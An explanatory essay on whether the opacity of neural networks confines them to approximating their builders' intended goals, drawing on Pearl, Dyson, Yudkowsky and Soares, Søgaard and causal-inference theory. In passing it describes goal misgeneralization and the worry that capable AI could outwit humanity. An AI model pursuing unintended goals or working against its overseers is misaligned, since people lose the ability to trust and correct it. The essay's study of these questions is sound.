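# Does the Opacity of Neural Networks Limit Them to Approximating Their Intended Goals?

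## The claim and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but a training procedure sets their values, adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers work this way, and the largest hold hundreds of billions of these numbers or more.

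Because no person picked the numbers, we can't simply read off from them why a network does what it does. Some critics conclude that a program that nobody understands, and that only fits its data, may come close to what its builders wanted but will not fully achieve it. The parts of this view come from people who disagree about much else, and some of them would reject parts that others contributed. Following the argument requires a rough idea of how training works.

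### How gradient training works

Researchers call the adjustable numbers parameters. Gradient training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a measured error.

Take a program far too small to be of use, which predicts how many minutes a kettle needs to boil from the litres of water in it. It has two parameters, w and b:

predicted minutes = w × litres + b

Suppose w starts at 3 and b at 1. (Real networks start from random values.) In the first training example, a kettle holding 2 litres boiled after 9 minutes. The program predicts 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, which is two minutes short. Training uses a single score, called the loss, to measure how bad the prediction is. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is (7 − 9)² = 4.

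The procedure then works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. These rates together make up the gradient. For w the rate is 2 × (prediction − truth) × litres, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. For b it is 2 × (−2) = −4. Both are negative, so raising either parameter would lower the loss. The procedure raises each one by a small multiple of its rate, here 0.05:

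- w goes from 3 to 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 3.4
- b goes from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2

After this one update, the prediction for 2 litres is 3.4 × 2 + 1.2 = 8 minutes, and the loss has dropped from 4 to 1.

The second example is a kettle with 1 litre that boiled after 4 minutes. The program predicts 4.6, which is too high, so the same arithmetic lowers w to 3.34 and b to 1.14. The prediction for 1 litre improves to 4.48, but the one for 2 litres worsens from 8 to 7.82. If the procedure keeps alternating between the two examples, w approaches 5 and b approaches −1, which fit both exactly. With those values, the program also predicts that a tenth of a litre will boil in minus half a minute. Training did not reveal this error because neither example involved so little water.

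Large networks differ from the kettle program in size and arrangement, but training updates them with the same kind of step. A language model, the type of network behind a chatbot, first trains on text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four and about 0.69 if it was one in two. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the rates for all the parameters in one pass backwards through the network. Later stages of training often replace the text with a reward, a score for good outputs, and adjust the parameters to raise it.

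Most of the parameters are weights. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. If the second input falls to 0, the activation is 1. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with the input.

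Anyone who has a network's file can look at every weight and record every activation, but researchers have to find its features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as combining several edges into a wheel.

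### What the builders want and what training measures

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In the kettle program, it is the squared error on two examples. The intended goal is what the builders or users want from the system, whether or not anybody wrote it down. For example, a hospital may want a program that finds pneumonia, but the program's training objective may be agreement with the diagnoses that doctors gave for old X-rays, including the wrong diagnoses.

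Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote about this gap in John Brockman's essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He takes up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Russell compares the failure to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Even when the objective is sound, the network can learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with the intended goal in training. This failure is known as goal misgeneralization.

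### Where the claim comes from

The essay closest to the whole claim is Judea Pearl's "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", in the same Brockman collection. Pearl, of UCLA, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. He grants that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) gives the right results most of the time, but writes that when it doesn't, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what ...". The user cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program or the method, or whether the environment has changed.

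Pearl's alternative to neural networks is the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities, which he developed in the 1980s. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he explained what made Bayesian networks transparent. Older medical programs copied a physician's rules of thumb, whereas his modelled the disease, setting out which symptoms to expect from malaria or flu. Users therefore understood why it gave a result and how to modify it when circumstances changed. With deep learning, he told Ford, one lets the system "adjust the parameters without knowing the function that connects input and output".

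Pearl does not think that opacity makes a system useless. He observes that the human brain works marvellously even though people don't understand it. They can
 manage without that understanding because their brains all work the same way, which lets them instruct and learn from one another. A robot as opaque as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would not share this similarity with its owners, and they would have to retrain it after every slight change in its task or surroundings. Pearl ends by comparing opaque learning systems to Babylonian astronomy. The Babylonians predicted the heavens more accurately than the Greeks but had no account of what the heavens were. The Greeks had wild physical pictures of the heavens, which led Eratosthenes to measure the Earth. Pearl thinks opaque learning systems may get only as far as the Babylonians did, predicting accurately without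 explaining what they predict.

The astronomers also object that deep learning has no model of what lies behind its data, which is a separate complaint from opacity. Pearl made the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), saying, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." The model he finds lacking is one of cause and effect, the subject of what he calls the ladder of causation. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he lists "model-free", "black-box" and "function-fitting", the last from his UCLA colleague Adnan Darwiche, as names for the same purely statistical way of working.

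Darwiche's term describes the kettle program well, because the program uses two numbers to fit a line to two points, and nothing in it represents heat or the kettle's power. Darwiche means the term partly as a compliment, since he and many others were surprised that fitting functions to data could reproduce abilities such as recognising objects. He also holds that the resulting functions only approximate these abilities and are sometimes wrong. Others adopted the term. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), a catalogue of ways to combine learning with reasoning, applies both his term and Pearl's to the vast majority of modern machine learning.

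In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) makes a much more sweeping claim about understanding. He lists three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, is that a control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, from the mathematician John von Neumann, is that the simplest complete description of a complex system is the system itself. The third is that a system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and that "any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand".

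Dyson offers no proof of the third law, though the second suggests a reason for it. If no description of a brain is shorter than the brain itself, there may be nothing that would count as understanding it. He also points out a loophole, since people can build a thing without understanding it. The law therefore does not rule out intelligent machines, but he thinks it does rule out proving that they are good, which leaves people to take their goodness on faith. His essay is mainly about analog computing, and he treats the neural networks of computer science as mostly digital simulations of the real thing. Applying the law to a present-day chatbot therefore stretches it somewhat, even though its wording covers any system.

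The newest source is also the most alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI made by current methods would be a catastrophe. On the book's companion website, in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they describe what engineers get when they demand a new ability from an AI: a "mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer" that tweaks a hundred billion numbers by trial and error. ("Trial and error" undersells the procedure a little. As the kettle shows, the gradient says which way to move each number before anything moves.)

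Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists can build these systems without understanding them. They say that engineers understand the code they write, but that this code only adjusts the numbers, and the AI is what the process produces. Experts in growing such systems may not have looked at any of the numbers inside one for months. An engineer can know the update rule perfectly and still have no idea what a billion parameters do together after a trillion updates.

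### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their parts, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody writes the rules by which a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Gradient training sets them.
2. So the network is opaque: its builders and users do not know how it gets from input to output.
3. The network fits its data without a model of what produces the data.
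4. So it matches the intended behaviour only where training tested it.
5. So it is at best an approximation to its intended goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the first premise most directly, and Pearl makes essentially the same point in his remark to Ford about adjusting parameters. This premise distinguishes neural networks from older AI, in which programmers wrote a system's knowledge by hand as logical statements that anyone could inspect.

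The second premise has the most supporters. Pearl, Dyson, and Yudkowsky and Soares all hold some form of it, but they don't all mean the same lack of knowledge. Pearl's user cannot find the cause of a particular failure, a practical problem that might in principle have a practical remedy. Dyson is talking about understanding a mind as a whole.

Pearl and Darwiche supply the third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need it and might well deny it, because they fear networks that become very capable, and a system would probably need some working model of the world to outwit humanity. The sources disagree most on this point. Pearl thinks curve fitting will leave machines short of human intelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about machines that surpass it.

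There are two ways to argue for the fourth premise. Pearl argues from the absence of a model. In *The Seven Tools*, he reports that current systems fail to recognise or react to circumstances they were not programmed or trained for, and he presents causal models as the solution. Geffner (2018) argues similarly in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that learning from data has had considerable success but produces black boxes, which lack the flexibility, transparency and generality of systems that work from an explicit model. Geffner compares the two kinds of system to the fast, intuitive and the slow, analytical sides of the human mind.

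Safety engineers instead reached the fourth premise by reasoning from opacity, before deep learning was widespread. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. In one of them, from 2009, Nusser explains that engineers distrust neural networks, even those that score very well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that a network will perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. If engineers cannot inspect a system, they have to rely on tests, which cover only the cases that somebody thought to run.

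The two routes lead to slightly different premises. Pearl's leads to a prediction about the network. If it has no model of what produces its data, we should expect it to go wrong outside its training, as the kettle program does with a tenth of a litre. The engineers' route leads only to a limit on what people are entitled to believe about the network, because if it is merely opaque, it may or may not go wrong there, and nobody can say in advance.

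The word "approximation" in the last premise comes from Darwiche, and the pessimism comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, whose "mostly-working answer" works in training and may not work elsewhere. Darwiche was thinking of targets such as naming the objects in a picture, where one can count the mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of what an AI ends up trying to do. Russell's point about purposes adds another possible mismatch, between what people want and the objective they manage to write down. The five-step argument uses "approximation" for all three.

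### A permanent limit, or a fact about present methods

People who make the argument seldom say how long they expect it to hold. It has two versions, which require different evidence.

The strong version of the argument holds that any network produced by gradient training will be opaque, however good the tools for studying it become, and so will never do better than approximate what its builders intended. Dyson's law is of this kind, since he writes that no amount of supervision by programmers can ever close the loophole. Pearl took a similar position on the third premise. On his research group's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he wrote that he had answered no to the question of whether the data-fitting methods of deep learning could ever acquire the ability to reason about causes. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research is more guarded. He thinks that explanation "may never win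 the race against complexity" as models grow, but that this matters less than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and the explanation of it are wrong.

The weak version is only that the five steps hold for networks as people now build and study them. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that very little is known about the inner workings of these systems, but better tools could change that. Geffner writes that researchers need to bridge a gap between learners and model-based systems, which presumes that they can. MIRI's article likewise recommends investing in techniques that would make opaque methods more transparent.

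Pearl has moved partway from the strong version to the weak one. In a 2023 interview, which the blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes at length, he said he had to reconsider his proof after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had not allowed for training data made of text, in which people have already written down what causes what.

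## What it means for a network to be opaque

Opacity is a lack of knowledge, so whether something is opaque depends on the person. A radio is opaque to most of its owners but not to the engineer who designed it. Many philosophers of computing start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The relevant elements are roughly the steps that justify the result. Which steps are relevant also depends on the person, since one mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

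This kind of opacity may be temporary, because the radio's owner could take a course in electronics. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where a person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements of a process. He was writing about computer simulations and thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every step of such long, fast computations.

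Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take "impossible" to mean impossible for a human being with limited time and mental capacity. It can't mean logically impossible, because there is no contradiction in a person reading through a trillion multiplications. They also distinguish having access to the steps from being able to check them all. The owners of a large neural network have complete access, but checking every step would take longer than anyone lives.

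Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that both of these definitions are too narrow. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats opacity as a matter of degree, which suits neural networks well because researchers can now interpret parts of some networks and not others. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them. Humphreys's definition concerns the humans' situation. This matters a great deal when someone tries to draw conclusions about the system.

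### What exactly people don't know

A person can know a program well at one level and hardly at all at another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
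- Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Creel argues that each can occur without the others. Climate modellers, for example, often patch their code in ways that have no basis in theory, to make the parts work together. After enough patches, they may be able to read any given line and still not know what algorithm the whole program follows. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, so the data may be corrupt even if the scientists understand both the algorithm and the code perfectly.

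Trained networks lack functional transparency. People could trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

People easily confuse knowing how training works with knowing what a particular network has learned. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* cites a mathematical theory of training by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin to dispute Yudkowsky's remark that the matrices in neural networks are opaque. The theory describes networks by their broad properties, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of listing its atoms. Among other things, it predicts how large the training steps should be in each layer. A commenter objected, asking whether anyone could tell from the weights of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, if it had the fact wrong or was playing dumb when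 it stated that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. The post's author conceded that the commenter might be right. Even a complete theory of training would not answer Yudkowsky's complaint.

### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a similar distinction and asks what causes each kind of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if human experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Doctors can explain a diagnosis in either way, by its input ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or by their training ("your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer").

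Critics have blamed opacity on five properties of neural networks. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everybody considers transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and Naive Bayes classifiers, which score each feature of the input separately using simple statistics from the data.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
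|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Computing with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that are not just weighted sums of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities that nobody assigned a meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

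The three properties that fail the test are familiar from ordinary life. A rule about people over a certain height uses a continuous quantity, and anyone can follow it. An income tax that starts above a threshold is nonlinear in the same way as a simple neuron that turns negative sums into zero. As for instrumentality, a network's internal quantities often combine several inputs, but mass is also a combination, volume times density. Such rules and quantities become hard to follow only when there are a great many of them, which Søgaard counts as size.

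Size alone can make even the simplest classifier opaque. Suppose a classifier judges film reviews by their positive and negative words. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can see how the positive words outweigh the negative ones. If a review is long enough, nobody can hold all the words that decided the result in short-term memory, even though the method is the same.

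The kettle program shows how incrementality works. Starting from w = 3 and b = 1, the 2-litre example followed by the 1-litre example gave w = 3.34 and b = 1.14. With the order reversed, the 1-litre example changes nothing, because the program already predicts its 4 minutes correctly, and the 2-litre example then gives w = 3.4 and b = 1.2. Someone who has only the final numbers and two examples could try both orders. With a billion examples and no record of the order, this is hopeless. (With enough training, the kettle program ends up in the same place whatever the order, and Søgaard makes an exception for guarantees of this sort. Large networks don't come with one.)

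Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. Size alone also seems a little too crude as a measure of opacity. A decision tree with a million endings may need only about twenty questions to reach any of them, so a person can follow how it reaches each answer without being able to understand the whole tree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes this distinction between the size of a model and the computation behind a single prediction. Neural networks are hard to understand in both respects, since they use a large share of their weights for every prediction.

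Even a much smaller version of a network can be too large for a person to grasp. Søgaard reports that some methods can remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. A summary that a person can hold in mind has to leave out much more, as a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* does. An explanation of a network is therefore usually an approximation, whether or not the network itself is one.

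Lipton doubts that opacity is special to neural networks. Linear models add up weighted inputs, as the kettle program does. Lipton argues that whether they are more interpretable than deep networks, as many people assume, depends on which of three things "interpretable" means. A person might be able to step through the whole model in a reasonable time, understand what each part stands for, or understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models have the advantage on training. But nobody can step through one with many thousands of inputs, and its weights may be less meaningful than they look. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A linear model may also need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a neural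 network, which often works from raw data with a plain meaning, such as pixels.

### Why opaque does not mean inexact

The five-step argument depends on inferring approximation from opacity. But a system's opacity depends on what an observer understands about it, whereas its inexactness depends on how it compares with its target. When an observer learns how a network works, the network becomes less opaque, but its outputs stay the same. We should therefore expect to find opaque networks that match their targets exactly, as well as transparent programs that don't.

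For a start, networks can be exact. The following one, which I wrote by hand without any training, finds the larger of two numbers, p and q. It has three neurons, each of which turns negative sums into zero:

- Neuron A computes p − q.
- Neuron B computes q.
- Neuron C computes −q.

The output is A + B − C. For p = 7 and q = 5, the activations are 2, 5 and 0, and the output is 7. For p = 3 and q = 5, they are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The output is the larger number for every pair, because B − C always equals q, and A adds p − q only when p is larger.

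Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, does the same for longer programs, such as one that sorts a list. It translates them into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Apart from rounding, the network computes what the program specifies on any input of the kind and length it was built for. Someone who receives only the weights, however, sees just a file of numbers. An expert might guess that they were compiled, because compiled weights are tidier than trained ones, but the sender can disguise them. As Søgaard notes, reordering alone makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function, and ten items have more than 3.5 million orders. The disguised network is opaque to the recipient, though not to the sender, and it still computes exactly what the program specifies.

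A readable program can still be wrong. The rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year is easy to understand and correct from 1901 to 2099, but it fails for 1900 and 2100. Professional code has similar faults. Creel describes errors that the field had not noticed in CLASS and CAMB, two standard cosmology software packages. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found the errors by running the same model in both packages and comparing the results.

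A trained network can also match its target exactly without anyone understanding how it works. Suppose a network learns to add hours on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. There are only 144 pairs of hours, so its builders can test them all. If every answer is right, the network is exact, even if nobody has looked at its weights. For a task with too many inputs to test, a network might also be exact, but testing alone could not establish that.

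Premise 2 therefore cannot support premise 5 by itself. A critic could fairly answer that these examples are unusual. People compile a network when they already have the program, and they train one when they don't, as with recognising pneumonia on an X-ray. Opacity and error will then often occur together, because both arise from not knowing the right rule. Opacity is then a reasonable warning sign of error but not a cause of it, so the argument still needs premises 3 and 4 to explain why a trained network should miss its target.

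### Finding, explaining and repairing errors

Opacity causes more trouble after something goes wrong. Pearl complained that users of deep learning have no clue what to fix. Anyone who learns that 1900 was not a leap year can quickly correct the leap-year rule and see exactly which other years the correction affects. The owners of an opaque network with the same fault can train it further on the year 1900, but they can't see what else this will change. Even the kettle program got worse at one example while learning the other.

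Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Presumably these patients had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed care, it might give patients with asthma less treatment and make the prediction false. In a readable model, doctors can find the entry for asthma, work out why it is there and change it. In a large network, the same association may be spread over thousands of weights that also do other things.

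Partial knowledge may help with only some of this work. Creel describes how Google researchers investigated an image classifier by starting from random noise and repeatedly altering it towards what the network would label a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training images had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had found the fault and a plausible explanation for it, but nobody could easily say which neurons to modify. Creel notes that the usual remedy in such cases is to retrain the network, perhaps with more photographs of dumbbells on their own.

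On this reading, the second premise is more useful for showing that a network is hard to repair than for supporting the fifth premise. These are separate issues, since an inexact system may be easy to repair, and an exact one may be impossible to repair if its owners later want something different from it. Even when engineers can't inspect an opaque network, they can still test and retrain it, which is how they corrected networks long before they could interpret any part of one.

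### Trusting people and machines on their record

People are opaque too, and we trust them anyway, just as we trust drugs that we can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they have evidence that both drugs work. A plausible explanation can even lead to harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the disease from returning. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

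Søgaard thinks doctors are more opaque than networks. He imagines a doctor called Mary, all of whose sleep apnea patients happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. Every computation in a network can be inspected, and its builders could in principle keep a complete training history, while Mary has forgotten most of hers. This is a fair point about access, but it is less convincing about understanding, since patients can ask Mary about her reasons and dispute them, even if her answers are unreliable.

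Durán and Formanek offer a general account, called computational reliabilism, of why opaque computation can deserve trust. It says that people are justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup is likely to be good too, even if nobody understands how the machine works. A lucky cup from an unreliable machine doesn't make another good one likely.

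They list four sources of evidence for reliability. Researchers can verify that the code correctly solves its equations and validate the results against measurements, check whether differently built models agree, look at what has worked and failed in the past, and ask experts. As an example of agreement between models, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy gave close predictions of when it would peak, though their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10 per cent. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the account from simulations to algorithms generally. Verification does not carry over well to neural networks, though, because it compares a program with equations that somebody wrote down beforehand, and there are no such equations for what a trained network has learned.

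A good record may also hide rare but disastrous errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses Humphreys's objection that a single terrible error can be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán's example is a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If it repeats the error, the fault is probably systematic, and investigators should ask which of their grounds for trusting the program was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

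The most serious objection to the argument from track records is that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. Durán and Formanek say only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, and they warn against moving a successful method to a completely different domain. A face-recognition program with an excellent record may fail when people start wearing masks during a pandemic. Durán's solution is to make the claim of reliability conditional, so that it covers bare faces but not masked ones.

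This works if people know which conditions matter. Masks are an obvious change, but Durán also mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Its owners might have tested it with new animals, cameras and photographers without learning that snow affected its answers. To judge whether a situation is similar to earlier ones, people need some idea of what the network relies on, which they don't have if the network is opaque.

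People already have a rough idea of when human experts will fail, partly because, as Pearl remarked, human brains work alike. A patient can guess that a doctor will do worse when tired but not when the X-ray has a different border. Networks can fail in ways that no one would think of. Lipton cites image classifiers that changed their answers after alterations too small for people to see, and he suggests that we have more reason to hand over control to a model if it errs only where humans also err. Some uses avoid the problem because people or programs can check each answer separately, as with a machine-checked proof. In medicine, they often can't. A 2025 review by Blackman finds the case against black-box medical algorithms compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every system that lacks an explanation.

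Readable software can also fail in new conditions. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's and too large for the 16-bit integer in which the software was meant to store it. Engineers could read the code, but nobody had adequately checked it against the new flight path. Afterwards, however, investigators could trace the disaster to one conversion between number formats, so engineers knew what to correct before the next launch.

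## What it means for a network to be model-free

Since opacity alone does not make a network inexact, the five-step argument also needs its claim that a network fits its data without a model of what produces the data. Critics often express this by calling networks "model-free", but people use that term for at least three things:

- Training without a model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives rewards. It is model-free if nobody supplies it with predictions of what its actions will do, or trains it to make such predictions.
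- Having only associations. For Pearl, a model-free system has statistics about which things occur together, but nothing about which things cause which.
- Containing no world model. Nothing in the trained weights represents an environment in a way that would make its states or changes predictable.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the usual definition in reinforcement learning: model-free methods learn from experience which actions to take, or how much reward to expect, "without explicitly constructing a predictive dynamics model". The word "explicitly" matters because a program may end up with such a model even if nobody set out to build one. Zhu also finds the term "world model" ambiguous, since researchers apply it to video generators, simulators and predictors of physical systems, and some would say that even a rule for choosing actions implicitly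 contains one.

### How model-free training can produce a world model

A robot might be trained on a row of icy squares. When it drives forward, it reaches the next square 8 times out of 10 and otherwise slides back to where it was. On each turn its trainers name a square, the robot acts once, and it receives a reward of 1 if it lands on the named square and 0 if it doesn't. Its program keeps a table with an expected reward for every combination of current square, action and named square. After each turn, it moves the entry for that turn's combination a little towards the reward it received.

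This is ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. Nobody described the ice to the program or trained it to predict where the robot would go. But when the robot is on square 3 and the trainers name square 4, driving forward earns an average reward of 0.8, which is also the probability that this moves the robot to square 4. After enough turns, the table comes close to a complete list of such probabilities, so the program contains a world model that anyone could use to predict the robot's movements.

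A system can also have a world model that contains only associations. A network trained on years of weather records may predict storms well from a falling barometer. But the records alone are not enough to show that pushing the barometer's needle down by hand won't cause a storm.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl's ladder sorts questions about the world into three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing. Pearl's example is that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The usual notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x.

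The middle level is intervention, or doing. The shop may want to know what will happen to sales if it doubles the price of toothpaste. It can't tell from old sales figures, even if the price has been that high before, because the market conditions that drove the price up then may not hold now. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone makes x happen.

Counterfactuals, at the top, concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as what Joe would earn now if he had finished college. We can't answer this directly by experiment, because we can't observe the same person both finishing college and not finishing it.

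An invented drug in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how far apart the answers can be. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to some disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have.

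- Association: 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't.
- Intervention: if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2 per cent would have lived if they had taken it.

A network trained on the patients' records could learn the 74 and 32 per cent survival rates perfectly. But if an official mistook the difference between them for the drug's effect and prescribed the drug to everyone, survival would fall from 44 per cent, the rate when the doctors prescribed, to 25 per cent.

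### The causal hierarchy theorem

Making a network larger and giving it more data may not enable it to work out the effects of interventions from associations. An example with two pairs of lamps shows why.

In model A, a fair coin determines whether lamp X is on. Lamp Y copies X 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. In model B, a hidden fair coin U determines whether lamp X is on, and lamp Y copies U, not X, 90 per cent of the time. Here 1 means on and 0 means off.

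| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps are on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Y is on, given that an observer sees X on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is on, if someone turns X on by hand | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y is on, if someone turns X off by hand | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both models give P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9, and the other observable frequencies match too, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B. Turning X on in model B doesn't affect the hidden coin, so Y is on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Training a network on more observations of the lamps therefore doesn't help it distinguish the two models.

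The observations do narrow the answer a little. Half the time X would have been on anyway, and turning it on by hand then changes nothing, so Y is on in 90 per cent of those cases. In the other half, Y might be on anywhere from never to always. The probability must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.95, which is consistent with both models and many others.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lamps are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers systems with a finite number of observable variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. For almost all such systems, the facts on one level of the ladder do not determine all the facts on the levels above. "Almost all" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

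There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because every system has an alternative that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the observed variables depend on one another, the proof constructs this alternative by making one hidden variable determine them all, as the coin U does in model B.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case but would have lived without it in the second, yet the trial's results are the same in both. Observations and experiments together do settle the counterfactuals in some cases, such as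 when Y always copies X exactly, with no chance involved.

Pearl argues that a system stays at the level of association, whatever its training objective, as long as it optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them. This holds even when designers of deep learning systems guard against fitting the training data too closely, which they often give as a reason that they do more than fit curves.

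This is probably the best theoretical support for the five-step argument. A network can match the lamps perfectly in everything that training tested and still be wrong by 0.4 as soon as somebody flips a switch. But neither opacity nor the use of a neural network causes this error. A table of four frequencies would have the same fault, and so would a human statistician who knew nothing else about the lamps.

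The theorem also concerns only what follows from the data alone. Researchers regularly infer causes from observations by adding assumptions about which variables can influence which, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that this can't be done. Anyone who knows that the lamps share no hidden cause, and that Y can't affect X, can conclude that turning on X by hand will light Y 90 per cent of the time.

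### Data that contain actions, experiments and text

Many networks learn from more than passive observation. A robot that switches lamp X on and off at random will soon discover which model is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention and learning from fixed sets of examples at the level of association. This makes the term "model-free" particularly confusing, because a model-free program in reinforcement learning usually learns from interventional data, which a model-free system in Pearl's sense lacks.

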